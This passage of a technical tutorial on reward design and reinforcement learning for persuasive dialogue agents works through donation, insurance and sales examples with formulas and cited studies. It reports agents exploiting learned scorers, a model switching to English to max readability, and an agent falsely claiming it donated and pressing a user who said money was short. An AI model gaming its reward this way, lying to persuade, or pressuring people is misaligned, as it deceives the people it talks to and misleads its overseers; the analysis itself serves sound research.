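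| Kirti and colleagues, runner-up | Strategy 0.20, intent 0.30, context 0.10, non-repetition 0.20, judge 0.20 | 3.91726 |
| Samad and colleagues, chosen | Repetition 0.1, consistency 0.1, emotion 0.55, persuasion 0.25 | 11.25 |
| Samad and colleagues, runner-up | Repetition 0.1, consistency 0.1, emotion 0.1, persuasion 0.7 | 11.26 |

These small differences in perplexity come with large differences in the reward. With the runner-up's weights, the judge's preference for the second insurance reply would contribute 0.10 points instead of 0.175. In the empathy design, perplexity would be almost the same whether most of the weight went to matching emotions or to matching strategies.

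Perplexity is also an odd basis for these choices, because it measures how well the model predicts the replies in the dataset, whether or not those replies persuaded or satisfied anyone. In the insurance dataset, GPT-4o wrote most of the conversations and people then reviewed them, so a low perplexity there mainly shows that the model can predict the kind of sales conversation GPT-4o writes.

Equal weights don't give terms equal influence either. In the camera formula, success changes the reward by a third of a point. Naturalness is the probability of one exchange out of about a hundred possible exchanges, so it will usually be small. If it varied between 0.02 and 0.20, it would change the reward by only 0.06.

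A designer can instead start from example conversations, decide which should score higher, and choose weights that produce that ranking. In the donation formula, let a be the weight on agreement and c the weight on change of mind. A broken promise scores a − c and an honest refusal scores 0. If a broken promise should never score higher than an honest refusal, c must be at least as large as a, which means raising c from 0.2 to at least 0.4. But raising it to 0.4 would also reduce the score for someone who declines and then gives a dollar from 0.2 to 0. To avoid that, the designer would have to penalise only broken promises.

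Choosing the reward's terms one at a time is also risky. The personality-aware system could compute agreement from the strategy labels or from the utterances themselves, and which method led to higher predicted donations depended on the other terms in the reward.

### Hand-set values and predicted ones

A hand-set value is easy to inspect. In *Refine and Imitate*, a strategy earns 3 points and a plain reply earns 2, so anyone can work out the consequences before training begins. As with any act reward, though, the extra point doesn't depend on whether the strategy works.

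A predicted term can be closer to what the designer cares about, because the predictor learns from what people did or how they felt, but its usefulness depends on the accuracy of the prediction. In the personality-aware system, the predictors account for about 16% of the variation in donations (R² = 0.155), 6% in change of mind and 1.5% in agreement. The agreement figure is not statistically distinguishable from zero, yet agreement has a weight of 0.4, so much of the variation in that term may be noise.

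Hiraoka and colleagues built their predictors from the same 34 conversations as their list of acts. Their satisfaction score depends only on how often the agent asks questions and how often it commits itself to something, as in a promise or an offer. During training, the user-side term works much like an act reward, because the agent can change its satisfaction score by doing either more or less often, while a simulated customer's reaction has no direct effect on the score.

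The persuasion-success score uses more information about the customer. It depends on how long the conversation has lasted, which camera the customer liked at the start, and which cameras the customer now believes meet their main need. To raise this score, the agent has to change something about the simulated customer, or at least change how long the conversation lasts.

Hand-set formulas also depend on predictions, since a classifier's labels determine which replies get 3 points and which get 2. Shi and colleagues originally planned to reward replies that another classifier labeled persuasive, but dropped the plan because training exploited that classifier's errors.

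Even when a model supplies the score, people decide what the model should predict, which examples it learns from, how often the agent receives the score and how much the score counts. In the camera task, the researchers counted only a sale of camera A as success, even if another camera would suit the customer better. In *PersuaRL*, the researchers wrote the judge's instructions. If those instructions required accuracy for a 5 and left out the phrase about making the product seem essential, different replies could earn the most points, even with every weight unchanged.

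## Errors in the reward specification

A reward function can give its highest scores to behaviour that its designer never wanted. Most of the errors that cause this are visible in the training logs, which record the acts, points and outcome of each conversation. The designer has to log each term of the reward separately to see these errors, because the total can rise while donations fall.

### Paying for acts instead of results

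Suppose the charity agent gets 3 points for each appeal and 10 for a donation of any size. One policy makes three appeals and gets a donation from 60% of users. Another makes eight appeals and gets one from 40%. Without discounting, their average returns are:

- Three appeals: 3 × 3 + 0.6 × 10 = 15
- Eight appeals: 8 × 3 + 0.4 × 10 = 28

Training therefore favours the policy that brings in a third fewer donations. If the bonus per appeal is b, the policy with more donations earns the higher reward only when 3b + 6 > 8b + 4, or b < 0.4.

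With the bonus at 3, an extra appeal raises the expected return unless it lowers the chance of a donation by 30 percentage points or more. Hardly any single appeal lowers it that much, so the agent will keep appealing for as long as the conversation lasts. Discounting doesn't change which return is higher. With a discount factor of 0.9, and the user deciding on the turn after the last appeal, the returns are 12.5 and 18.8.

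In the logs, the number of appeals per conversation rises while donations stay flat or fall. The act reward also makes up a growing share of the return, from 9 of the 15 points in the first policy to 24 of the 28 in the second.

An agent can earn more by adding appeals only if its rewards add up over turns. Shi and colleagues gave 3 points for a persuasive strategy but scored each reply separately, so their model had no such incentive. The bonus had a small effect. With reinforcement learning, 51.2% of the model's candidate replies contained a strategy, compared with 49.6% without it. The same point values could produce a very different agent if the reward were summed over whole conversations.

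The simplest repair is to remove the bonus. Keeping it below the threshold also works, but the threshold depends on donation rates that the designer doesn't know before training. Another option is to give the bonus for only the first three appeals, which gives the two policies 15 and 13 points. The state then has to include the number of appeals so far, because the reward for the next appeal depends on it.

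*Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* allows at most three donation proposals per conversation when generating training data. It describes no such limit for the trained agent, which picks the act with the highest Q-value.

### Guidance that cancels out

Designers have a good reason to add act bonuses, since a donation at the end of a conversation gives the agent little guidance about the turns before it. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that can guide the agent without changing which policy is best. The designer assigns each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. On every turn the agent then receives, on top of its ordinary reward,

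F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the state before the turn and s′ the state after it. This method is called potential-based shaping.

For the charity agent, the potential could follow the user's stage of agreement. It might be 0 at the start, 1 once the user asks about the charity, 2 once the user agrees to donate, and 0 again when the conversation is over, however it ends. With γ = 0.9, one conversation could go like this:

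| Turn | What happens | Φ before | Φ after | F | Discounted F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Credibility appeal; the user asks about the charity | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.900 |
| 2 | Emotion appeal; the user asks another question | 1 | 1 | −0.1 | −0.090 |
| 3 | Proposition of donation; the user agrees | 1 | 2 | 0.8 | 0.648 |
| 4 | Agent asks how much; the conversation ends | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1.458 |
| | Total | | | | 0 |

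The agent gets points as soon as the user moves forward and loses a little on a turn that changes nothing. At the end it gives back what it gained. This happens in every conversation because the sum telescopes, meaning that each potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign:

(γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + … = γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

Here T is the number of turns. The last potential is zero, so only −Φ(s₀) remains, and the agent can't influence its starting state.

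If a designer rewards changes in the predicted donation, as described in the previous section, and adds a reward for the actual donation, the designer must also set the prediction to zero once the conversation is over. Otherwise, the agent is still rewarded for a conversation that ends with a high prediction and no donation.

The same cancellation works for individual acts. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, goes through the proof in lecture slides. It starts from the equation for Q-values, subtracts Φ(s) from both sides, and adds and subtracts γΦ(s′) on the right:

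Q(s, a) − Φ(s) = R(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max (Q(s′, a′) − Φ(s′))]

The first two terms in the square brackets are F, so the whole line is the Q-value equation for the shaped reward, and its solution is Q(s, a) − Φ(s). Shaping lowers the value of every act in a state by the same amount, Φ(s), so their ranking stays the same.

In the first section's example without an act reward, asking immediately was worth 0.40 and appealing first was worth 0.378. If the current state has a potential of 0.3, these values fall to 0.10 and 0.078. The potential of the state after the appeal doesn't affect them, because the shaping reward adds it on one turn and subtracts it on the next. Klassen adds that the values of any policy shift in this way, so a policy that is nearly the best under the shaped reward is also nearly the best under the original one. This is useful because training seldom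 finds the best policy.

A plain bonus for a dialogue act isn't a potential-based reward. The agent gets the bonus even if the appeal doesn't change the user's state, whereas a potential-based reward F would then be zero without discounting. Klassen illustrates the problem with a bicycle that loses 1 point per step, gains 3 extra for each step in the right direction and gets 100 at the goal. A step forward and a step back earn 2 − 1 = 1 point, so the bicycle can earn more by circling forever than by reaching the goal. If the potential instead rises by 3 at each position towards the goal, a step back loses 3 extra points and the two steps together lose 2 points. He also quotes researchers whose simulated bicycle earned points for riding towards the goal and lost none for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres.

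The charity agent would have a similar loop if it earned points each time a user agreed to donate and lost none when the user withdrew. It would earn more points from a user who agreed, withdrew and agreed again than from one who agreed once.

The appeal bonus can be turned into a proper shaping reward by setting the potential to 3 times the number of appeals so far. Without discounting, the agent still gets 3 points for each appeal, but it loses all of these points when the conversation ends. The plain bonus omits this final deduction. With the deduction, the returns of 15 and 28 become 6 and 4, so the better fundraiser gets the higher return.

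Ng and colleagues also proved that any other form of added reward may make a worse policy earn the most reward, unless the designer can rely on further facts about the task.

The ideal potential is the value of the state, which for this agent is the expected donation from that point on. A designer could estimate it by averaging what people at each stage went on to give. A poor estimate may slow learning, but it doesn't change which policy is best. The same is true when the classifier mislabels a user's turn, because whatever reward a wrong label adds on one turn is subtracted on the next. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that an agent with shaping makes the same updates as one whose Q-values are initialized from the potential, so the potential acts as an initial estimate that the agent corrects with experience.

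The evidence from dialogue is encouraging but limited. El Asri, Laroche and Pietquin trained a restaurant-information system on 600 simulated conversations in *Reward Shaping for Statistical Optimisation of Dialogue Management* (2013). One version received points for changes in the estimated value of the state, and another received the conversation's score at the end. On 200 new simulated conversations, the first averaged 0.13 and the second 0.007, but their 95% confidence intervals (about ±0.1 each) overlap. The points also replaced the final score instead of adding to it, so the guarantee doesn't strictly cover this design.

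Shaping also can't correct errors in the outcome reward. If the designer rewards only donations, the best policy with shaping is still the one that raises the most money, regardless of how it affects the user.

### Mistaking correlation for cause

Designers often decide which acts to reward by looking at conversations that went well. Shi and colleagues gave strategies an extra point, reasoning that strategies "such as emotion appeal" had been effective in Wang and colleagues' human conversations. But Wang and colleagues found no overall link between emotion appeals and donating, and even a strong link wouldn't show that an act caused the donations.

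Suppose half of all users are interested before the conversation starts, and 80% of them donate. Of the other half, 20% donate. Persuaders can usually tell the two groups apart, and they offer to match the donation in 70% of conversations with interested users but only 20% of the rest. The offer has no effect on anyone. In 1,000 conversations, the results would be:

| Users | With offer | Donated | Without offer | Donated |
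|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interested | 350 | 280 | 150 | 120 |
| Not interested | 100 | 20 | 400 | 80 |
| All | 450 | 300 (67%) | 550 | 200 (36%) |

In each row, the donation rate is the same with and without the offer, which looks very effective only when the rows are combined. An agent rewarded for making the offer would make it to everyone, and the overall donation rate would stay at 50%. As the agent used the offer more, the logged donation rate in conversations that included the offer would fall from 67% to 50%. Petrova and colleagues' figures for matching offers could have arisen in the same way.

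The camera-selling agent may be a real case of a misspecified reward. Hiraoka and colleagues predicted satisfaction from how often the salesperson asked questions and made commitments. When 13 people talked to the system, their satisfaction was significantly lower than in simulation. The researchers attribute this to the simulator, which they had trained on little data, and to the predictor, which had learned from whole conversations but had to score single turns. The salespeople may also have asked more questions when a sale was already going well, in which case asking more wouldn't raise satisfaction. The experiment can't separate these explanations.

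One fix is to compare only users who were in the same state before the act, which means comparing within rows of the table. This works only if the state records whatever guided the persuader's choice, and a persuader may have noticed things that no label captures. A more reliable method is to let the agent decide at random, in a small share of conversations, whether to make the offer. In those conversations, interested and uninterested users are equally likely to get the offer, so any difference in donations comes from the offer or from chance.

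*Causal Discovery and Counterfactual Reasoning to Optimize Persuasive Dialogue Policies* instead tries to infer causes from recorded conversations. The researchers generated counterfactual dialogues, which are versions of the recorded conversations with different acts, and trained the policy on them. Because these dialogues never took place, a model trained on dialogues and the resulting donations has to predict how much each one would have raised. If that model has learned that matching offers correlate with donations, it will predict larger donations for counterfactual dialogues that contain them, repeating the original mistake of treating correlation as causation.

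### Terms with unequal spread

Hiraoka and colleagues gave equal weight to satisfaction, persuasion success and naturalness in their reward. In simulation, their trained agent did better than one choosing acts at random on the first two, but not on naturalness. One reason they give is that naturalness varied less than the other two terms, so training favoured those.

Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out the size of this effect for GRPO, a common method for training language models. GRPO generates a group of replies to the same message, adds up the reward terms for each reply and normalises the totals within the group, as in the previous section's table of five replies. The result, called the advantage, sets how much more or less likely training makes the reply. If the terms are uncorrelated and the group is large, the correlation between one term and the advantage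 is

σᵢ / σ

where σᵢ is the standard deviation of that term and σ is the standard deviation of the total. With two terms whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the total has a standard deviation of √26, or about 5.1. The correlations are then 0.20 and 0.98, so training largely ignores the first term even though both have the same weight.

Ichihara and colleagues saw this when they trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward had one term for accuracy and one for readability, and the readability term varied more. With a small Llama model, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 while accuracy fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example, the model stopped writing Japanese and returned a simple English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. A separate language model acting as a judge preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only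 35.6% of the time. Two other models also lost accuracy, but the judge still preferred their translations to those from before training.

Kirti and colleagues used GRPO on their five-term insurance reward, comparing eight candidates on each turn. The judge's influence therefore depends on how much its scores vary among the candidates, as well as on its weight of 0.35. If the judge gave all eight a 4, its score would have no effect on that turn's training.

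As a fix, Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each term separately and then adding the results. Each of K uncorrelated terms then has the same correlation with the advantage, 1/√K, or 0.58 for three terms. It also no longer matters whether the designer measures donations in dollars or cents. With this change, the Llama model's accuracy was 0.66 and its readability 0.69, and the judge preferred its translations 68.8% of the time.

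If eight replies have almost the same politeness score, normalising divides by their tiny standard deviation and turns meaningless differences into large ones. Normalising also removes any weights the designer applied beforehand. *GDPO* (2026) applies the weights after normalising, so that they still reflect the designer's priorities.

According to *GDPO*, when one objective is much easier than the others, the model often maximises it regardless of how the rewards are weighted. For example, an agent that asks for charity donations can make an appeal in any turn, but it can't make the user donate. The fix is to give the easier reward only when the harder one passes a threshold. In the paper's experiments, models trained this way did better on the prioritised objective than models trained with a larger weight on it.

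This repair doesn't fully solve the appeal-counting problem. If the agent gets its 3 points per appeal only when the user donates, the averages are:

- Three appeals: 0.6 × (10 + 9) = 11.4
- Eight appeals: 0.4 × (10 + 24) = 13.6

The worse fundraiser still gets the higher reward, though by a much smaller margin. The condition raises the highest safe bonus from 0.4 to about 1.4. A larger bonus also requires a cap on the number of appeals that count.

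Logging the average and standard deviation of each reward term shows whether some terms vary more than others. If a term's average stays flat while the total reward rises, the term may vary too little to affect training. If its average falls, the agent may be sacrificing that term to increase another.

### Gaming a learned scorer

Before settling on a fixed score for each kind of reply, Shi and colleagues tried to reward persuasiveness directly. One expert held ten conversations with their model and, on each turn, marked every acceptable reply among ten candidates. This took three hours and produced 1,077 labelled replies. The researchers used 861 to train a classifier, the "response imitator", whose labels matched the expert's on 79.4% of the remaining 216.

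The model received a reward for replies that the imitator selected. The imitator tended to favour common sentences, and its errors accumulated. The model learned to exploit these errors and ended up producing common sentences all the time.

The 79.4% figure applies to replies that the model wrote before this training. Training shifts the model towards replies that the scorer overrates. For example, if a scorer's only mistake is to accept bad stock sentences, and these make up 5% of the replies, it is 95% accurate. If the model then learns to write only those sentences, the same scorer is wrong every time.

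A rising average score is a warning sign if the number of different sentences is falling. A designer can also compare the scorer with a second judge not used in training. If the scorer's ratings keep rising and the second judge's don't, the model is probably exploiting the scorer. Ichihara and colleagues used their separate judge this way and treated its judgments as the main result. In their translation test, the readability scorer gave almost full marks to a text in the wrong language.

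Shi and colleagues then trained the model with the fixed points instead, and kept the imitator only to choose among finished replies when the system talked to users. An imperfect scorer does less harm there because, although it may pick the wrong reply out of ten, its mistakes don't lead the model to write more replies like it. Shi and colleagues also penalised the model for moving away from its original version, but the model still drifted further with more training.

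The same mechanism applies to any scorer used in training, including language-model judges, which are much more capable than this classifier. Kirti and colleagues trained with one judge, Prometheus, and tested with another based on a GPT model. The second judge rated a small Llama model 3.95 out of 5 on average with their method, up from 3.48 when the model had only imitated the example conversations. Human raters also preferred the new replies. These results make it unlikely that the gain comes only from quirks of Prometheus, but it could still reflect tastes that all the raters share, such as a liking for warm language. The replies that the researchers single out as more persuasive include assurances like "help is always just a call away".

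### What the reward leaves out

Anything the reward doesn't measure has a weight of zero, so the agent will sacrifice it for any gain in the terms that do count. The reward logs don't record this loss, so someone has to read the conversations to find it.

None of the formulas in the previous section includes a term for whether the agent's statements are true. Shi and colleagues print a conversation from a version of their system without reinforcement learning, in which the user asks whether the agent has donated. The agent is a program and can't have donated, but it replies that it has given $1, and the user decides to give $1 too. A reward based on donations would give this conversation the full reward and make such claims more likely.

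Suppose true appeals lead to a donation 40% of the time and invented ones 45%. At 10 points per donation, true appeals earn an average of 4 points and invented ones 4.5. The designer could add a fact-checker and a penalty for each appeal it flags. If it flags 20% of invented appeals and 5% of true ones, the penalty must be larger than 0.5 / (0.20 − 0.05), or about 3.3 points, for true appeals to earn more. With a penalty of 1 point, invented appeals would still earn more.

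Kirti and colleagues warn that inaccurate statements can cause harm in insurance. Experts checked the agent's statements in the 50 conversations that served as models for the dataset, and annotators reviewed the generated ones. But this checking affects only the examples the agent starts from, not the rewards it gets in training.

The reward also omits the user's means. In another conversation printed by Shi and colleagues, the user says they would love to help but have only just started working. The agent keeps appealing, and the user eventually gives 50 cents. Any donation-based reward would count this as a success. The user also gave the conversation the top rating on all five questions, so a satisfaction term would have raised the reward further. To account for the user's means, the designer would need a separate label for statements of hardship and a rule for how such a statement affects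 the reward.

Adding a missing term to a reward can introduce a new error. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* includes a change-of-mind penalty, which reduced withdrawals after agreement and slightly improved donations in simulation. But the agent loses the same points when a user withdraws after realising that they can't afford the gift, so the penalty also gives it an incentive to keep users from reconsidering.

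## Training the policy

An agent learns the value of a dialogue act from how users respond to it. A designer can train the agent through conversations with live users, through conversations with a user simulator (a program that imitates a user), or on recordings of other people's conversations.

Live users respond realistically, but training an agent requires many of them. Hiraoka and colleagues trained their camera-selling agent on 10,000 simulated conversations. Their recorded sales conversations lasted about ten minutes each, so holding 10,000 with real customers would take nearly 1,700 hours. For a charity agent, paying 10,000 participants $2 each would cost $20,000.

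Live training also exposes people to the agent's experiments, because the agent has to try an act to learn whether it works. The camera agent chose its act at random 30% of the time during training. At that rate, a conversation with five agent turns has an 83% chance of including at least one random act. With live users, a random act could be an emotion appeal to someone who has just lost their job.

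Learning is "online" when the agent learns from conversations it takes part in, with a person or a simulator, and "offline" when it learns only from a fixed collection of conversations. In *How to Ask for Donations?*, Tran, Alikhani and Litman (2022) used online learning to develop donation policies for individual users. *Personality-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Persuasive Dialogue with LLM-Driven Simulation* cites that paper as the motivation for how it structures conversations.

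Training against a simulator is inexpensive and puts nobody at risk, but the agent learns to persuade the simulator, and what it learns may not work on people. Recorded dialogues show how real people responded, though only to what the recorded persuader said.

### One Q-learning update

Q-learning is a value-based method, which means that the agent estimates the worth of each act and then picks the best. After every turn it corrects one estimate:

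Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

The target is r + γ max Q(s′, a′), and the learning rate α sets how far the estimate moves towards it. The agent doesn't need to know the transition probabilities, because the states users reach over many conversations reflect them.

Suppose a user has asked about the charity and the agent makes an emotion appeal, which it currently values at 0.30. The appeal earns no points, but the user now sounds interested. In that new state the best act is to propose a donation, with an estimate of 0.50. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9:

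- Target: 0 + 0.9 × 0.50 = 0.45
- Error: 0.45 − 0.30 = 0.15
- New estimate for the appeal: 0.30 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 0.315

The agent then proposes a donation and the user gives $1, worth one point. The conversation is over, so the target is 1, and the estimate for proposing rises from 0.50 to 0.55. The next time an emotion appeal leads to an interested user, the appeal's target will be 0.9 × 0.55 = 0.495. The donation therefore affects the estimate for the appeal only in a later conversation, and the estimates for earlier acts later still.

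An act reward changes an act's estimate immediately. If the appeal earned 0.2 points, its target would be 0.65 and its new estimate 0.335. Early in training, act rewards can therefore influence the policy more than outcomes do.

### Q-learning with a neural network

A table of Q-values works only if the same states keep coming up. The personality-aware system describes each state with 465 numbers, so exact repeats are very unlikely, and a neural network estimates the values instead. 384 of the numbers represent the text of the conversation, and the other 81 are an estimate of the user's personality, which the system updates from the latest exchange. The system learned to make this estimate from survey answers in the PersuasionForGood data, which cover 25 numerical traits and seven categorical ones, with each categorical trait encoded as eight numbers (25 + 7 × 8 = 81).

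The network is a "dueling double deep Q-network". A deep Q-network takes in the state and gives a Q-value for every act, here 27 of them. "Dueling" means that it estimates the value of the state, V, separately from the advantage of each act, A, and then combines them:

Q(s, a) = V(s) + A(s, a) − average A

Suppose there are only three acts and the state's value V is 0.40. The advantages are 0.12 for proposing a donation, 0 for a credibility appeal and −0.03 for an emotion appeal, which average 0.03. Subtracting this average from each advantage and adding V gives Q-values of 0.49, 0.37 and 0.34. Separating V from the advantages helps when a user has more or less decided, because the network can learn whether the state is good or bad from any act the agent used there.

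"Double" refers to a correction for overestimation. If three acts are each worth 0.40 but the estimates are 0.35, 0.41 and 0.47, taking the maximum gives 0.47. The system therefore keeps two copies of the network. It uses the online copy, which changes throughout training, to choose the best next act, and the target copy, which it updates only every 500 steps, to estimate that act's value. If the target copy's estimate for proposing a donation is 0.45, the target for an unrewarded appeal that led to this state is 0.99 × 0.45 = 0.4455. If the online copy's estimate for the appeal was 0.30, the loss is the squared difference, (0.4455 − 0.30)² = 0.021, and training adjusts the network to reduce it.

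With a discount factor of 0.99, the agent gains little by being quick. A reward on turn 10 keeps 91% of its value, compared with 39% at a discount factor of 0.9.

The system learns from 1,000 simulated conversations in which a separate program, not the policy being trained, samples strategies at random. The program follows an agenda, a set of rules that excludes some combinations of appeals and limits how often certain acts occur. The trained policy chooses acts only during testing. If the network overestimates an act's value during training, it therefore can't correct the error by using the act more often and observing how the simulated user responds.

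### Simulated users

Hiraoka and colleagues built their simulator from the 34 recorded sales conversations. On each turn, the simulator samples the customer's next general act, such as asking a question or saying nothing. For each camera, it also samples whether the customer now believes the camera meets the need they care about most. The probabilities depend on the customer's previous act or belief, the agent's latest act and framing, and the camera the customer liked at the start.

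Nothing in that list records how often the agent has already said the same thing. Suppose a piece of praise convinces an unconvinced simulated customer 20% of the time, and convinced customers stay convinced. Repeating it ten times would then convince 89% of customers. A real customer who has ignored the first nine attempts is unlikely to be as receptive to the tenth. The simulated customer also can't end the conversation, although the recorded customers could leave at any time. An agent could therefore learn from this simulator that persistence works and never drives customers away.

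The agent can't observe what the customer believes, so it estimates this with a model that has the same form and inputs as the simulator's. During training, the agent's estimates therefore tend to match the simulated customer's beliefs, even where both models are inaccurate for real customers.

Language models can simulate far more varied users. In the personality-aware system, Mistral-7B, a small open model, plays the donor and writes each reply from the conversation so far. In one printed conversation, the agent asks how much the user would like to give, and the simulated user answers, "Would $2.0 feel comfortable for you today?" and adds that this would feed five children for a month. The reply belongs to the persuader's role, but the system labels it as the user naming an amount.

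Users simulated by language models also tend to be too easy to persuade. *Interactive Dialogue Agents via Reinforcement Learning on Hindsight Regenerations* (Hong, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that many language models not adapted to the task gave overly agreeable replies in formal language. If only 5% of simulated users refuse, 1,000 conversations contain 50 refusals, on average fewer than two for each of 27 dialogue acts, so the agent learns almost nothing about how to respond to them.

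These errors matter because training maximises the return under the simulator's transition probabilities, not those of real users. In the first section's example without an act reward, an emotion appeal raised the chance of a $1 donation from 40% to 42%, and the best policy was to ask immediately. Suppose a simulator wrongly puts the chance after an appeal at 60%. Appealing first is then worth 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.54, more than the 0.40 for asking immediately, so the trained agent will make the appeal to everyone, even though the reward function is unchanged and contains no mistake. The problem wouldn't show up in the training logs either, because simulated donations do rise.

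### Scoring alternative replies without a simulator

Shi and colleagues argued that a simulated persuadee with varied responses is as hard to build as the persuasive agent itself. Their training method, DialGAIL, avoids the need for one. It is a policy-gradient method, so it changes the probabilities of replies directly instead of estimating Q-values. Training starts from a language model already trained on the charity conversations. After each recorded conversation, DialGAIL updates the model using the normalised points for the human reply and the ten candidates on every turn.

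The update limits how much a batch of replies can change the model. For each reply, let ρ be its probability under the new model divided by its probability under the old one, and let A be its normalised points. The quantity to maximise is

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

where "clip" replaces any ratio outside the given range with the nearest limit. Take the invented reply "Even fifty cents would help", which had normalised points of 0.10, and set ε at 0.2, a common choice. If its probability rises from 1% to 1.3%, the ratio is 1.3, but the formula counts only 1.2 × 0.10 = 0.12. Raising the probability further would add nothing. For the polite reply without a strategy, at −0.15, there is likewise nothing to gain from lowering the probability by more than 20%.

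These limits apply to single updates, and many small changes can still add up. DialGAIL therefore has a second restraint, based on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of the original model. If the original was equally likely to give either of two replies and the new model gives them 80% and 20% of the time, the divergence is 0.22. (The printed objective adds this term, so it acts as a penalty only if its weight is negative.)

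The model still drifted, so Shi and colleagues stopped training after 35 conversations, which contained 350 turns and 3,850 replies. Its predictions of held-out conversations were best after the seventh training conversation and then got worse.

DialGAIL needs little data and doesn't experiment on users, but the agent can't learn to plan ahead. The recorded user always responds to the human persuader's reply, so none of the ten candidate replies can affect the rest of the conversation. For instance, the agent can't learn that asking early on whether someone has children makes a later appeal more effective.

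*PersuaRL* is also limited to recorded conversations, which continue unchanged whichever helper models the policy consults. Kirti and colleagues therefore describe the choice of helpers as a single-step decision on each turn. GRPO compares eight combinations of helpers on each turn and updates only the policy that chooses them. The model that writes the replies stays fixed during this step, so that changes in score can't come from changes to that model.

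Next, the writing model trains with the output of the best-scoring combination of helpers in its prompt. It learns to predict the recorded agent's reply, not the reply that earned the highest reward, so the reward affects the writing model only indirectly, through the helpers' output.

### Learning from rewritten conversations

Offline Q-learning can take later turns into account, but it is prone to overestimating the value of rare acts. Suppose that in a given state, users gave an average of $0.40 after 200 recorded credibility appeals and $1 after each of two guilt appeals. With these averages as its estimates, the policy will choose a guilt appeal. An online agent would then make more guilt appeals and correct the estimate, but an offline agent can't collect new data. Offline methods therefore keep their estimates low for acts with few examples in the data.

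The agent also can't learn a good strategy that no recorded persuader used. Hong and colleagues tried to address this by rewriting the charity conversations. A language model reads a finished conversation, including how the user reacted, and suggests something better the persuader could have said earlier. This is easier than finding the right words during the conversation. If the user later turns out to distrust charities, for example, the model can replace a sad story with facts about how the charity spends its money.

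A second language model then writes the rest of the conversation for both speakers. Hong and colleagues trained it on the recorded conversations so that the users it simulates would be less agreeable. In the third step, a language model estimates the donation, using some real conversations and their donations as examples. The final collection is five times the size of the original, so about four in five of its conversations are partly invented.

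The agent learns from this collection with an offline form of Q-learning in which each action is a token instead of a dialogue act. The only reward is the donation at the end. To write a reply, the agent adjusts the probabilities of an ordinary language model:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(α(Q − V))

α controls the strength of the adjustment. With α = 5, if a token's Q-value is 0.2 above the value of the state, its probability is multiplied by e¹ (about 2.7) before all the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1.

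Rewriting brings back the problem of simulated users, because nobody knows how the real person would have responded to the new sentence. Hong and colleagues noticed that the simulated users were still too average, so they trained an additional model of "hard" users on the quarter of conversations with the lowest rewards. But 46% of the original persuadees gave nothing. If the reward is the donation, that quarter therefore contains no donors, and the hard-user model is trained on no examples of a reluctant person changing their mind.

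### Choosing a persona on each turn

*DiPS* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2026) applies offline learning to persuading residents to leave their homes as a wildfire approaches. On each turn, the policy selects one of several operator personas rather than a dialogue act. Each persona consists of a description of a persuasion style and example replies, which a language model uses to write the message.

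The training data come from an earlier experiment in which people played the operator and experimenters played the residents by choosing from recorded lines. The reward is 1 on the last turn if the resident agrees to evacuate and 0 otherwise. A resident who agrees might not actually leave, just as someone who promises to donate might not donate, but the agreement still earns the full reward.

*DiPS* uses implicit Q-learning, which avoids estimating the value of acts that the data don't contain. It replaces the maximum over all acts with an expectile, a kind of average that gives more weight to high values. Suppose two personas in the data are equally common in a state and have values of 0.4 and 0.6. Their ordinary average is 0.5. If values above the estimate count nine times as much as those below it, the estimate v satisfies 0.9(0.6 − v) = 0.1(v − 0.4), which gives 0.58, close to the maximum.

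The data limit what the policy can learn about personas. Each persona comes from conversations with one resident, and each training conversation counts as using that persona throughout. The data therefore contain no switches between personas, although the trained policy can switch on every turn. They also don't show how two personas would do with the same resident.

In the recorded conversations with human operators, the babysitter Lindsay agreed to leave in all 12 of hers, while Bob, who doesn't want to stop working, agreed in 20 of his 26. If a new resident says something that either of them might have said, the policy may favour Lindsay's persona because she was easier to persuade. The state adds to this problem because it represents only what the resident has recently said and omits the operator's messages, including how often the operator has already asked.

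*DiPS* did worst of three methods with the first simulated residents but best when people played the residents. Zhang and colleagues then rebuilt the simulator, giving each resident explicit conditions for leaving. The van driver Ross, for example, agrees only after hearing a concrete transport plan. The new residents resist more realistically, but an agent trained on them could learn a new shortcut. In a text conversation, the operator can satisfy Ross by promising a vehicle, whether or not one exists.

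### Planning during the conversation

A designer can also skip training and have the agent simulate possible continuations before each reply. *A General Highly Accurate Online Planning Method Integrating Large Language Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) does this with one language model playing both speakers. The planner gives each dialogue act a weight, plays out complete conversations, and raises the weights of the acts in the best one. Suppose three acts start equally likely and the best conversation uses the first. With a step size of 1, the first act's weight rises by 2/3 and the other two fall by 1/3 each, which raises the first act's probability from 33% to 58%.

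The planner repeats this at two levels, so with ten repetitions at each, it would simulate 100 conversations before every reply. Hong and colleagues limited a similar planner to ten so that users wouldn't wait too long.

The results of planning still depend on what the designers assume about the simulated user. Wang, Zhang and their co-authors classify the charity task as collaborative, although the persuader and the persuadee may want different things. The planner's general reward is 1 for success, minus 0.001 for each turn. Ten more turns of persuasion therefore increase the expected reward if they raise the simulated chance of success by more than one percentage point.

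## Testing whether higher reward means better persuasion

A rising return during training shows that the agent is earning more points. To find out whether it is also persuading people, a designer can run four tests, starting with the cheapest:

1. Compare the reward with the real outcomes of conversations that played no part in building it.
2. Run the trained policy with simulated users.
3. Run it with people.
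4. Remove one part of the reward at a time, retrain, and run each version with people as well.

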